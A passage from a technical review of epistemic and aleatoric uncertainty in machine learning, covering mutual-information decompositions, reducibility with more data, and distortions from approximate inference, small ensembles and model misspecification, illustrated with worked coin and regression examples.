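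Schweighofer and colleagues object, for a different reason, that mutual information compares each model's prediction with the average prediction as though the average were the truth, even though it may be a prediction that no credible model makes. The trick coins, for example, average to a fair coin, which the forecaster knows she doesn't have. Their measure draws two models independently from the posterior and takes the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. It equals the mutual information plus the reverse mutual information, which is the expected divergence of the average prediction from the individual ones. For two equally likely models that predict 0.1 and 0.9, these terms are 0.531 and 0.737 bits, which sum to 1.268.

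The next table applies the three measures to beliefs about a coin. The variance figures are sums over heads and tails, and the others are in bits.

| Belief about the bias | Mutual information | Label-wise variance | Pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.279 | 0.167 | 0.721 |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 0.5 | infinite |
| 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.02 | 0.058 |
| 0.8 or 1.0 | 0.108 | 0.02 | infinite |

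Label-wise variance satisfies the third property, since it gives the last two beliefs the same score. It does not satisfy the first, since it still scores the trick coins three times as high as the uniform belief. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, adopt it for language models, arguing that mutual information violates all three properties and label-wise variance does not. But the proofs of Sale and colleagues show that the two measures differ only on the third property, the one about shifts.

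Replacing mutual information with variance also made little practical difference. Sale and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on pictures of clothing and measured how often a handwritten digit received a higher epistemic uncertainty score than a picture of clothing. The digit scored higher 89.5% of the time with mutual information and 88.2% with variance. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, the figures were 76.0% and 76.1%.

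Pairwise divergence doesn't restore the first or third property, and Schweighofer and colleagues reject the first outright. It does make the total grow with the spread of the belief. Adding the pairwise term to the same aleatoric part gives 1 bit for the fair coin and 1.44 bits for the coin of unknown bias. However, the measure can become infinite if one model gives zero probability to an outcome to which another gives a positive probability. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists a pairwise version based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds 1 bit but is less sensitive.

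Schweighofer and colleagues tested their epistemic measure on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with four ways of producing a set of models and two kinds of difficult image. It separated the difficult images from ordinary ones better than mutual information did in seven of the eight comparisons. The biggest gain, from 0.694 to 0.813 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, came from an ensemble that varied only the last layer of the network. But total entropy, which does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, scored slightly higher there, at 0.819.

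### Properties for numerical predictions

The properties listed were written for classification. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), Bülte and colleagues introduced axioms for regression in 2025 and assessed entropy and variance against them. The first property cannot carry over unchanged because no uniform distribution exists over all real numbers. For real-valued outcomes, the entropy-based aleatoric term can be negative, which violates the simplest requirement, non-negativity. The variance-based epistemic term does not capture disagreement about the size of the noise.

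## Whether mutual information measures what more data would remove

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as the part of a model's uncertainty that more data would remove. If mutual information measures this part, it should predict how far the model's uncertainty falls as the training set grows. To test this, we need a definition of the fall that does not rely on mutual information. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* gives one that starts from a decision.

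### Uncertainty as the loss of the best action

Suppose someone must choose an action a before she learns an outcome z, and a loss ℓ(a, z) measures how badly the action turns out. After n training observations, her model gives z the distribution p_n. Bickford Smith and colleagues define her uncertainty as the expected loss of the best action she can take, judged by her own model:

U[p_n] = min over a of E[ℓ(a, z)], with z drawn from p_n.

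The loss determines the measure. If the action is a single number and the loss is squared error, then

E[(a − z)²] = Var(z) + (a − E[z])².

Under squared error, the best action is to report the mean of p_n, and the expected loss that remains is the variance. If the action is a full probability forecast a and the loss is −log a(z), the expected loss is the entropy of p_n plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p_n and a. Reporting p_n itself makes the divergence zero and leaves the entropy. If the action is to call heads or tails and a wrong call loses 1, the remaining expected loss is the probability that the best call is wrong. When p_n gives heads a probability of 2/3, these three measures of uncertainty are 0.222, 0.918 bits and 1/3. Bickford Smith and colleagues trace the idea of measuring uncertainty by the expected loss of the best action to work by DeGroot in 1962 and Dawid in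 1998.

The next step is to ask how much this uncertainty would fall with m more observations. The fall, U[p_n] − U[p_(n+m)], can be negative. A forecaster who has seen the coin of unknown bias land heads once has 0.918 bits of entropy, and if the next toss is tails, she is back at 1 bit. Since the fall depends on which data happen to arrive, Bickford Smith and colleagues average it over the data that a stated policy would produce. The policy might be to label photographs at random, or to ask an expert about one of them. Letting m grow without limit gives

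U[p_n] = expected fall with unlimited data + expected uncertainty that remains.

The terms on the right are the reducible and irreducible parts, and they depend on the loss, the learning method and the policy. The definition doesn't require a posterior, so it covers any method that turns data into predictions.

### An estimate made from the model's own beliefs

With logarithmic loss, the reducible part of the uncertainty is how far entropy would fall with unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues show that mutual information is only an estimate of this fall. Suppose unlimited data would single out one parameter setting h. The remaining entropy would then be H[p_h], but the modeler does not yet know h. Her best estimate of it under squared error is its posterior average, E[H[p_h]], which is the conditional entropy. Subtracting this from the total entropy, which she knows, gives the mutual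 information.

For the coin of unknown bias, the mutual-information estimate is 0.279 bits, but unlimited tosses would remove no entropy if the coin is fair and the whole bit if it is two-headed. If we drew many coins from the uniform prior and tossed each one forever, the entropy would fall by 0.279 bits on average, as estimated. For an individual coin, the estimate is right only if the bias is near 0.2 or 0.8. Its root-mean-square error over the prior is 0.27 bits, almost as large as the estimate.

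Bickford Smith and colleagues measured such errors in two conjugate models, whose posteriors have exact formulas. One learned the bias of a coin that was actually fair, and the other learned the mean and variance of a Gaussian, both actually 1. They calculated the mutual information after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations and averaged the squared errors over 50 random seeds. The mutual information could be a coarse estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty when there were few observations, and it improved as their number grew. This error arises because a model with little data simulates future data poorly. It is separate from the distortions caused by approximate inference or a wrong model, since inference was exact and both models contained the true distribution.

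The errors can be much larger with neural networks, although approximate inference also contributes to them. In the experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 ensemble trained on 1% of the images had a total uncertainty of 0.942, of which 0.232 was estimated to be epistemic. Training on all the images reduced the total by 0.823, to 0.119. Guessing that all the uncertainty would disappear would have been much more accurate than the epistemic estimate. Bickford Smith and colleagues draw the same conclusion from these results, but caution that the study did not meet the assumptions of their proofs.

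### Why the score still works for choosing training data

BALD, the active-learning method that uses mutual information to choose examples for labeling, works even though mutual information predicts the long-run fall poorly. In the active-learning experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, total entropy tended to be the better estimate of that fall, but choosing examples by mutual information produced better models.

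Their explanation is that mutual information also estimates how much the posterior's entropy will fall after the next observation, which is what Houlsby and colleagues designed the score to do. The true value of this one-step gain averages over outcomes from the real source, whereas mutual information averages over outcomes the model simulates. In both conjugate models, mutual information was closer to the one-step gain than to the long-run fall.

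The coin shows how different the two targets are. All the figures in this table are in bits and assume a uniform prior.

| Tosses so far | Actual coin | Mutual information | Long-run fall in entropy | Expected gain from the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fair | 0.279 | 0 | 0.279 |
| None | Two-headed | 0.279 | 1 | 0.279 |
| One head | Fair | 0.197 | −0.082 | 0.123 |
| One head | Two-headed | 0.197 | 0.918 | 0.345 |

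Before any tosses, mutual information exactly equals the reduction in predictive entropy from the next toss for both coins, because heads and tails are equally informative about the bias. After one head, it differs from the change the next toss will produce, but the error is smaller than for the long run. The fair coin's entropy will rise from 0.918 bits to 1 in the long run, and mutual information cannot represent an increase because it is never negative.

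Active learning usually labels one example or a small batch and then retrains, so the short-run gain is the one that matters. Bickford Smith and colleagues do not claim that mutual information will always track this gain better. They also consider BALD suboptimal when the goal is good predictions, because a label can reveal a lot about parameters that hardly affect the predictions of interest. Choosing the examples whose labels should most reduce uncertainty in those predictions can work better.

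They would give the infinite-data split less prominence, since nobody has infinite data, and instead estimate the fall in uncertainty for a realistic m. This still requires simulating new data from the model and often approximating the update. The simulated data and the approximate update are both likely to become less accurate as m grows.

### When the wrong data arrive

Whether more data reduces mutual information depends on the policy for collecting it. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which mutual information stays at its maximum however much data the learner collects. In a coin version of this case, a forecaster must predict a coin that is equally likely to be two-headed or two-tailed, but she can only practice with a different coin, which is fair. She learns nothing about the trick coin from the practice tosses, so after a million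 of them she still has 1 bit of total uncertainty, all of it mutual information that one toss of the trick coin would remove.

Young concludes that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty are inconsistent. All of the forecaster's uncertainty is epistemic if the term means the mutual information, but none of it is if the term means the part that vanishes with more training data. He proposes splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that only data from a different source would remove.

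The case is extreme because the training data never include the input that matters. If a small share of them did, the mutual information would vanish with enough data. But if that share is one in a million, a thousand cases have only about a 0.1% chance of including the input, so the result is almost the same as if the share were zero.

More data can even increase the mutual information. In one example, a forecaster must predict the result of one of two fair coins tossed out of sight, and the result of the other is the unknown parameter. The results are independent, so their mutual information is 0. Then a sensor reports that the coins match. Each result now determines the other, so the mutual information is 1 bit, although her forecast is still 1/2. Young shows that, in general, an observation reduces the mutual information by the amount of information it gives about the parameter, minus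 the amount it would give about the parameter to someone who already knew the outcome being predicted. For the sensor's report, the first amount is 0 and the second is 1 bit.

One reply is that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but notes that it makes reducibility depend on which data the learner may collect. He adds that researchers still use the stricter reading in practice, for example when they validate an epistemic estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows. Kendall and Gal did this by training on a quarter, a half and all of their photographs.

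Bickford Smith and colleagues avoid the contradiction by making the policy part of the definition. The forecaster's reducible uncertainty is 0 under the policy "toss the fair coin" and 1 bit under "toss the trick coin". They argue that mutual information estimates the long-run fall in uncertainty, but their argument assumes that the data would eventually single out one parameter setting, so it doesn't apply to the first policy.

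### Revealing the truth instead of gathering data

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, also derive uncertainty from a loss, but like Sale and colleagues they define epistemic uncertainty as the loss that learning the true probabilities would remove. This definition doesn't depend on the policy, so in Young's example the epistemic uncertainty is 1 bit whichever coin the forecaster can toss.

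Total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be defined with any proper scoring rule, a loss that forecasters minimize on average by reporting what they believe. Under logarithmic loss, the epistemic part is again mutual information. Under zero-one loss, which counts wrong predictions, the coin of unknown bias has a total uncertainty of 1/2, an aleatoric part of 1/4 and an epistemic part of 1/4. The epistemic part is the amount by which the bettor could lower her chance of losing with unlimited practice, from 1/2 to 1/4.

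The choice of loss can determine whether there is any epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster knows that a coin's probability of heads is between 0.6 and 0.9 and finds every value in that range equally credible. The mutual information is 0.030 bits, but the measure based on zero-one loss is 0, because she should call heads whatever the probability is. Hofman and colleagues describe this as the difference between uncertainty about the outcome and uncertainty about the best decision.

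More questionably, they then prefer measures that assume the learner forecasts by drawing one distribution at random from its belief, which they consider more faithful to that belief than forecasting the average. With squared error, this assumption exactly doubles the epistemic part, and with logarithmic loss it gives the pairwise divergence of Schweighofer and colleagues. But forecasting the average minimizes expected loss, so the learner can avoid the extra uncertainty by doing that instead.

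Alamri and colleagues reverse the usual way of scoring a model. Instead of drawing outcomes from the true distribution and scoring the model's forecast, they draw outcomes from the model and score them against the true distribution. The expected loss then splits into three parts:

expected subjective risk = bias + epistemic part + aleatoric part.

Under logarithmic loss, the last two terms are the mutual information and the conditional entropy, and the bias term is the divergence between the averaged forecast and the truth. For the untossed coin with an unknown probability of heads, the sum is 0 + 0.279 + 0.721 = 1 bit if the coin is fair, and 0.737 + 0.279 + 0.721 = 1.737 bits if its true probability of heads is 0.9. Only the bias term depends on the actual coin, and calculating it requires knowing that true probability.

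The labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" also depend on how the models will be used. If an engineer plans to deploy one member of an ensemble but has not chosen which, the disagreement between members is epistemic. If she deploys the averaged ensemble as a single model, the same disagreement becomes part of that model's entropy, which researchers conventionally call aleatoric. The expected loss is the same in both cases. This decomposition explains where mutual information comes from, but it involves no future data, so it gives no reason to expect that more data would remove that amount of uncertainty.

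### Whether to keep the two words

Bickford Smith and colleagues would drop the aleatoric–epistemic vocabulary. They show that researchers use "aleatoric" for four quantities that can all differ: the entropy that would remain after unlimited data, the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, and the conditional entropy. "Epistemic" also has several meanings, from the spread of the parameters to the long-run fall in entropy. They argue that the confusion is harming research because people design and evaluate methods assuming that these quantities are the same. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, object for a different reason: they argue that two categories are too few for language models that converse with their users.

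Others want to keep the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric". Hüllermeier and Waegeman link the need to distinguish at least two types of uncertainty to the safety requirements of practical applications. According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and others argued in 2026 that the dichotomy is sound and that its problems come from the limits of current mathematical frameworks. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) keeps the distinction but acknowledges that, for many practical sources of uncertainty, it depends on the chosen class of models. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds together, relies on the definition based on true probability.

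The case for keeping the words "epistemic" and "aleatoric" is stronger if they refer to that definition rather than to a formula. The fair coin and the two-headed coin differ in how much practice can help, and the proposed replacement also has two parts, reducible and irreducible. But the objections rule out using "epistemic uncertainty" as another name for mutual information, because a forecaster who correctly reports 0.279 bits of mutual information for an untossed coin can't promise that more tosses will remove that much of her uncertainty.

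## How approximate inference distorts the estimate

The 0.279 bits of mutual information for the untossed coin describe the forecaster's belief exactly, because Bayes' rule gives her posterior as a simple formula. A neural network's posterior has no such formula. Rescaling it to sum to 1 would require adding up prior times likelihood over every setting of millions of interacting parameters. Even a Gaussian posterior would be hard to write down, because it needs a covariance for every pair of parameters, which means about 8 trillion numbers for a network with 4 million parameters.

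When practitioners substitute a cheaper distribution for the posterior, the epistemic term measures disagreement within the substitute.

### What the substitutes are

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the exact posterior. It treats a parameter setting as the position of a ball on a surface that is low where the posterior is high. It repeatedly gives the ball a random push, simulates its path and records where it ends up. Over a long enough run, the ball visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. This takes an enormous amount of computation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) describes runs spread over hundreds of TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips. Researchers therefore use HMC mainly as a reference for judging methods that need less computation. HMC removes only the error that comes from approximating the posterior, so its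 estimate can still be wrong if the model is wrong.

Mean-field variational inference gives each parameter an independent Gaussian distribution, then adjusts the means and variances to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximation to the posterior. This takes two numbers per parameter instead of trillions in total.

A Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the parameters of a single trained network, using the curvature of the training loss to set its width. The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data determine the parameters well there. The most practical versions cover only the last layer, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* notes that this ignores uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

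Monte Carlo dropout, which Kendall and Gal used, also needs only one trained network, since each draw is a prediction with different units switched off.

A deep ensemble takes more computation than methods built around a single network, but its members start from different random parameters and usually settle in different low regions of the training loss. Single-network methods miss these other regions. But an ensemble includes only one point from each region and, as *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) points out, gives no estimate of the uncertainty around it. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) added dropout-like randomness to each member and obtained more accurate posteriors than regular ensembles in several settings.

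Better posteriors do not always give better predictions. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025), large plain ensembles matched or outperformed ensembles of Bayesian networks on data like the training data. But good predictions don't show that an ensemble's members disagree by the right amount. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* found that ensembles and HMC give distinct predictive distributions.

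### Two correlated parameters

With only two parameters, we can compare the approximations with the exact answer. Suppose y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ plus noise with variance 1, and the posterior is Gaussian with variance 1 for each parameter and a correlation of 0.95 between them. This posterior could come from a broad prior and about ten training cases at the input (1, −1). Those cases determine the difference w₁ − w₂ well but give no information about the sum w₁ + w₂.

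The exact epistemic variance at an input is

x₁² + x₂² + 2 × 0.95 × x₁x₂.

At (1, −1), where the data are, it is 0.1. At (1, 1), where the prediction depends on the sum, it is 3.9.

A mean-field fit approximates this long, narrow, diagonal posterior with two independent Gaussians. It minimizes a divergence that heavily penalizes putting probability where the posterior has almost none, so the fit shrinks until it lies inside the narrow shape. Each parameter gets the variance it would have if the other were known, which is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. The covariance term disappears, and the epistemic variance becomes 0.0975 × (x₁² + x₂²), or 0.195 at both inputs.

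With unit noise, an epistemic variance of v corresponds to ½ log₂(1 + v) bits of mutual information.

| Input | Exact variance | Mean-field variance | Exact mutual information | Mean-field mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3.9 | 0.195 | 1.146 | 0.129 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.0975 | 0.5 | 0.067 |
| (1, −1) | 0.1 | 0.195 | 0.069 | 0.129 |

The mean-field estimate is about nine times too low at (1, 1) and almost twice too high at (1, −1). Multiplying all the estimates by a constant can't correct both errors. The approximation also gives the familiar input and the unfamiliar one the same score, so it no longer ranks them. The estimate is too high only for inputs within about 9 degrees of the line through (1, −1), so underestimation is much more common here. Mean-field fits have a known tendency to underestimate uncertainty, which *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and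 colleagues, 2021) also attributes to the missing covariances.

For the same model, HMC would reproduce the exact values, given enough draws. A Laplace approximation that kept the full curvature would also reproduce them, because this posterior is Gaussian. A version that saves compute by ignoring interactions between parameters would again give each parameter a variance of 0.0975. An ensemble trained on the same data, with the prior as a penalty, would give zero epistemic variance everywhere, because the loss has only one minimum and every member would reach it.

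Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, shows the mean-field failure in a linear regression with 12 features. A full-covariance Gaussian recovered the true posterior, but a mean-field Gaussian could not. When Ober also estimated the prior's standard deviation from the same data, the mean-field fit gave 0.092 instead of the true 0.155.

Someone who had only the mean-field fit could not tell from its mutual information that anything was wrong. Futami, Iwata and colleagues (2022) prove in *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* that, if the model and the approximation are both correct, the mutual information of an approximate posterior is the expected extra loss from limited data. The value of 0.129 bits at (1, 1) is correct for a forecaster who holds the mean-field belief, and is wrong only as a description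 of what the data support.

### Dropout and the amount of data

If dropout keeps each weight in the two-parameter model with probability 1/2, the epistemic variance is (w₁² + w₂²)/4 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1). It depends on the size of the fitted weights and on the dropout rate, which the designer chose. As more data arrive, the weights approach fixed values, so the variance usually approaches a positive number instead of zero.

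*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves a general version of this objection, showing that copying the whole training set any number of times leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. The paper concedes that the lemma is somewhat contrived, but an exact posterior would narrow considerably if a hundred times as many cases gave the same results. A dropout estimate with a fixed rate may still fall as data accumulate, as it did in Kendall and Gal's depth experiment, but it is not guaranteed to. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes the same weakness as a design problem, since one rate controls both how strongly training is regularized and how much uncertainty the method reports. Some later methods learn the rate from the data.

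Le Folgoc and colleagues object to the shape of the distribution too. Dropout on P weights gives at most 2^P parameter settings, each made by setting some of the same fitted weights to zero. In a regression with ten weights, they listed all 1,024 settings and found that none was the true model, so dropout gave the true model a probability of zero. The settings also form many separate peaks even when the true posterior has only one. They conclude that dropout is better understood as changing the model than as approximating its posterior.

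### Overconfidence between clusters of data

When the training data form two separate clusters, a network should usually be less certain about inputs between the clusters than about inputs inside them. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in some simple cases, neither mean-field Gaussians nor Monte Carlo dropout can represent this difference in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

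The proof is short for dropout that leaves the network's inputs alone. Only the output weights w_i are then random, and they are independent, so the variance of the prediction f(x) is

Var[f(x)] = Σ Var[w_i] · u_i(x)² + Var[b],

where u_i(x) is the output of hidden unit i and b is a constant offset. Each u_i(x)² is a convex function of x, so their sum is convex. On a line between two points, a convex function never rises above the larger of its end values.

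Mean-field networks have random weights in the first layer as well, which loosens the limit. Along a line through the origin, the variance at a point between two others, and closer to the origin than both, cannot exceed the sum of the variances at those two points. If two clusters lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the origin and the variance is 0.01 at each, the variance between them can reach at most 0.01 with dropout and 0.02 with a mean-field fit. No change to the prior or the training procedure can raise these limits. As in the linear example, the limits arise because the approximations leave out correlations between weights. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative, so the variance would no longer have to be convex.

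Foong and colleagues confirmed that exact inference behaves differently. They trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points, using mean-field inference and dropout, and compared the results with HMC and with a Gaussian process, the infinite-width limit of such a Bayesian network. HMC and the Gaussian process gave almost indistinguishable results, and both were markedly less certain between the clusters than near the data. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident between the clusters as at them.

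The effect is less clear in deeper networks. Foong and colleagues also prove that, with two hidden layers, both approximations can match any continuous pattern of means and variances as closely as desired. But the usual training doesn't necessarily find these solutions, and similar overconfidence persisted in their small experiments. *Liberty or Depth* (2020) describes the theorem as promising and shows a synthetic case in which adding layers improved mean-field uncertainty between clusters. Both findings can be true, because a family of approximations may contain a good solution that training finds only sometimes.

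Ordinary tests can miss this failure. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) reports that mean-field inference performed well on a standard set of regression problems but could fail catastrophically on a version that tested predictions between separated groups of observations.

### The limits of small ensembles

A finite ensemble can distort the estimate even if its members are exact draws from the posterior. Christensen and colleagues show that a finite number of models cannot produce some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. If five models each predict one of two classes with complete certainty, their predictions can split only 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2. Their aleatoric uncertainty is zero, and their epistemic uncertainty can be only 0, 0.722 or 0.971 bits.

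To get a smaller positive value, at least one model must give probability to more than one class, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. Christensen and colleagues prove that, with two classes, the aleatoric part of a given total is smallest when all but one of the models are certain. For totals below 0.722 bits, those certain models must also agree. In the next table, four models are certain of the same class, and the fifth gives the other class a small probability. The figures are in bits, and the last column is the highest epistemic share that five models can reach at that total.

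| Fifth model's probability for the other class | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.141 | 0.094 | 0.048 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 0.0208 | 0.0162 | 0.0047 | 22% |
| 0.001 | 0.0027 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 | 17% |

The more confident the models are, the lower the limit on the epistemic share of total uncertainty, regardless of what they have learned. Adding models raises this limit. At a total of 0.0208 bits, for example, ten models can reach a share of 32%. For N models, the boundary of the impossible region extends only to an aleatoric uncertainty of log(2)/N, or 1/N bits, which is 0.2 bits for five models and 0.1 for ten. With more than two classes, the exact boundary is still a conjecture, supported by simulations.

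This limit is separate from the tendency of small ensembles to underestimate epistemic uncertainty on average. The average prediction of a small ensemble is pulled toward its own members, so they appear to disagree less. Christensen and colleagues reduce this bias with a jackknife correction, which leaves out each model in turn to estimate how the result depends on the number of models. For the five models that predict 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the correction raises the epistemic part from 0.425 to 0.518 bits. But it also raises the total to 1.093 bits, above the 1-bit maximum for two outcomes, so the correction is safer for comparing averages than for reporting the uncertainty of a single prediction.

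They then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, leaving out the last three classes of each. The networks had 4 million to 41 million parameters, and the researchers used both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. They measured how well each part of the uncertainty separated images of the missing classes from images of the seven used in training.

Adding models improved detection with both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates, and raised the epistemic share of the total. Some of the rise in estimated epistemic uncertainty came from a shrinking bias. After correcting for this bias, the average epistemic estimate stayed mostly flat as models were added, except when there were fewer models than classes.

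Larger networks were more accurate and better at detecting the three classes missing from their training data, but their epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty both shrank. The epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest networks, even though they had still never seen those classes. The aleatoric estimate often detected the missing classes better than the epistemic one, although epistemic uncertainty is the part that should rise on unfamiliar classes.

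### Epistemic collapse

This is called epistemic collapse, a fall in estimated epistemic uncertainty as models grow even though knowledge remains limited. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) studied it with Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles of ten networks, varying the width of simple networks and the number of training images. On MNIST, the epistemic estimate fell with more training data, as it should, but it also fell as the networks became wider. On CIFAR-10, the estimate was low for large networks trained on very little data, where Fellaji and Pennerath had expected it to peak.

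They found a similar pattern in an ensemble of ten ResNet18 networks, a standard image classifier. Its epistemic uncertainty rose with the number of CIFAR-10 training images up to about a thousand before it began to fall. Epistemic uncertainty also rose in the ensemble of Wimmer and colleagues when its training data doubled from 1% to 2%.

The collapse can ruin the detection of unfamiliar inputs. When Fellaji and Pennerath tested the simple CIFAR-10 networks on photographs of house numbers, large networks trained on little data gave the house numbers lower epistemic uncertainty than familiar images, so detection was worse than chance. The same happened with small networks trained on a lot of data, and the collapse in large models cannot explain that result. They did not determine the causes.

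Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, proposes that a large network acts like an ensemble whose members have already been averaged. The coin of unknown bias illustrates the effect. If each member of an ensemble is one draw from the uniform belief, the mutual information is 0.279 bits. If each member is instead the average of ten draws, nearly all members predict close to 1/2, and the mutual information falls to about 0.024 bits. The total is still 1 bit, so the lost epistemic uncertainty is now counted as aleatoric.

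Kirsch demonstrated this by dividing 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and treating each group's average as one model. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, mutual information on images of house numbers collapsed and detection slowly got worse. The number of groups fell from 24 to 2 at the same time, so the bias of small ensembles probably contributed to the decline. A toy regression avoids this problem by keeping ten groups throughout, and its epistemic uncertainty also shrank as the groups grew.

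Whether single networks average internally is less certain. Wider networks trained on MNIST had similar accuracy and lower mutual information, even on pictures of clothing, but they detected the clothing slightly better. Kirsch also suggests a link, which the paper calls speculative, to a theory in which infinitely wide networks all learn the same function whatever their random starting point. They do so only if their initial outputs are close to zero. Otherwise, part of each network's random initial function remains away from the training data, and the networks still disagree there.

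The limits on small ensembles offer another partial explanation, since larger networks are more confident and confident ensembles must have a low epistemic share. Christensen and colleagues say this is not the only cause. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) attributes the problem to poor approximation of the posterior rather than to mutual information. The experiment by Foong and colleagues supports this view, because its Gaussian process, which is the limit of an infinitely wide network, was still uncertain between the clusters. This result also casts doubt on Fellaji and Pennerath's expectation that epistemic uncertainty will keep rising with the number of parameters, since uncertainty under the exact posterior can level off as a network widens.

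One proposed remedy is to undo the averaging. Kirsch took a single wide MNIST network and learned ten masks, each selecting a different part of the network while keeping the training error low. The ten parts recovered most of the mutual information of a real ensemble of ten such networks, but their total entropy was worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's entropy. In large pretrained image classifiers, Kirsch removed the final averaging step and treated the predictions for different regions of the image as an ensemble. For the ResNet models, rejecting the images with the highest mutual information generally left more accurate predictions than rejecting those with the highest entropy under the original model, but the calibration error was worse.

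*On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* instead adds a term called the conflictual loss to the ensemble's training objective. In its experiments, this restored the expected behavior of epistemic uncertainty without reducing accuracy, calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Adding more ordinary members also raises the epistemic share, but the computation needed for training grows in proportion, and the networks most prone to collapse need the most.

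## How a wrong model gets counted as noise

Even an exact posterior can give wrong estimates of both kinds of uncertainty if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true outcome distribution. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the settings the modeler included, so it can't assign any to a true distribution outside the model.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.6, but the coin is fair. It lands heads 50 times in 100 tosses. The odds in favor of 0.6 are then (0.24/0.21)⁵⁰, or about 800 to 1. The mutual information between that probability and the next toss has fallen from 0.067 to 0.0003 bits, so she appears to have almost nothing left to learn, although 0.6 is wrong.

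The posterior favors 0.6 because it is closer to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence of the fair coin from a coin with bias 0.6 is 0.020 nats, and from one with bias 0.3 it is 0.087, so each toss raises the log odds of 0.6 over 0.3 by 0.067 on average. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves more generally that, for very large model families, the posterior concentrates near the distributions in the family with the smallest divergence from the truth. The result requires some conditions, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where the usual conditions are not enough.

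Sometimes two or more models are equally close to the truth, and *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) notes that the posterior can then alternate between them forever. If the forecaster allows only biases of 0.3 and 0.7, 55 heads in 100 tosses of the fair coin give odds of almost 5,000 to 1 for 0.7, and 45 heads give the same odds for 0.3. Chance variation in the tosses can therefore make her nearly certain of either wrong bias.

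### A straight line fitted to a curve

In regression, the error of a wrong model can end up in the noise estimate. Suppose y = x² plus noise with variance 0.01, and x is uniform from −1 to 1. The modeler fits a straight line with one noise parameter. By symmetry, the best line is flat, at the average of x², which is 1/3. Its squared error, averaged over the inputs, is

E[(x² − 1/3)²] + 0.01 = (1/5 − 1/9) + 0.01 ≈ 0.099.

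The learned noise variance tends to this value, which is about ten times the true noise variance. About nine-tenths of it is error from fitting a straight line to a curve.

With n training points and a broad prior, the epistemic variance at x is approximately 0.099 × (1 + 3x²)/n. The table uses n = 10,000.

| x | True mean | Prediction | Epistemic standard deviation | Learned noise variance | Actual mean squared error |
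|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.003 | 0.099 | 0.121 |
| 0.577 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.004 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.006 | 0.099 | 0.454 |

At x = 1, the prediction is off by 0.67, more than a hundred times its epistemic standard deviation. A million data points would cut that standard deviation to 0.0006 but would not reduce the error. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this lasting error with the influence of a bad prior, which fades as data accumulate.

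The total uncertainty is correct on average, because 0.099 is the line's mean squared error over all inputs. But almost all of it is mislabeled, and the total is too low at x = 1 and too high at x = 0.577.

The learned noise also depends on which inputs the modeler sampled. If x had been uniform from 0 to 1, the best line would have been y = x − 1/6 and the learned noise variance about 0.016, although the true noise is the same. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) calls a regression misspecified for a quantity if the best-fitting value of that quantity depends on the distribution of the inputs.

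### Bias and two sources of variance

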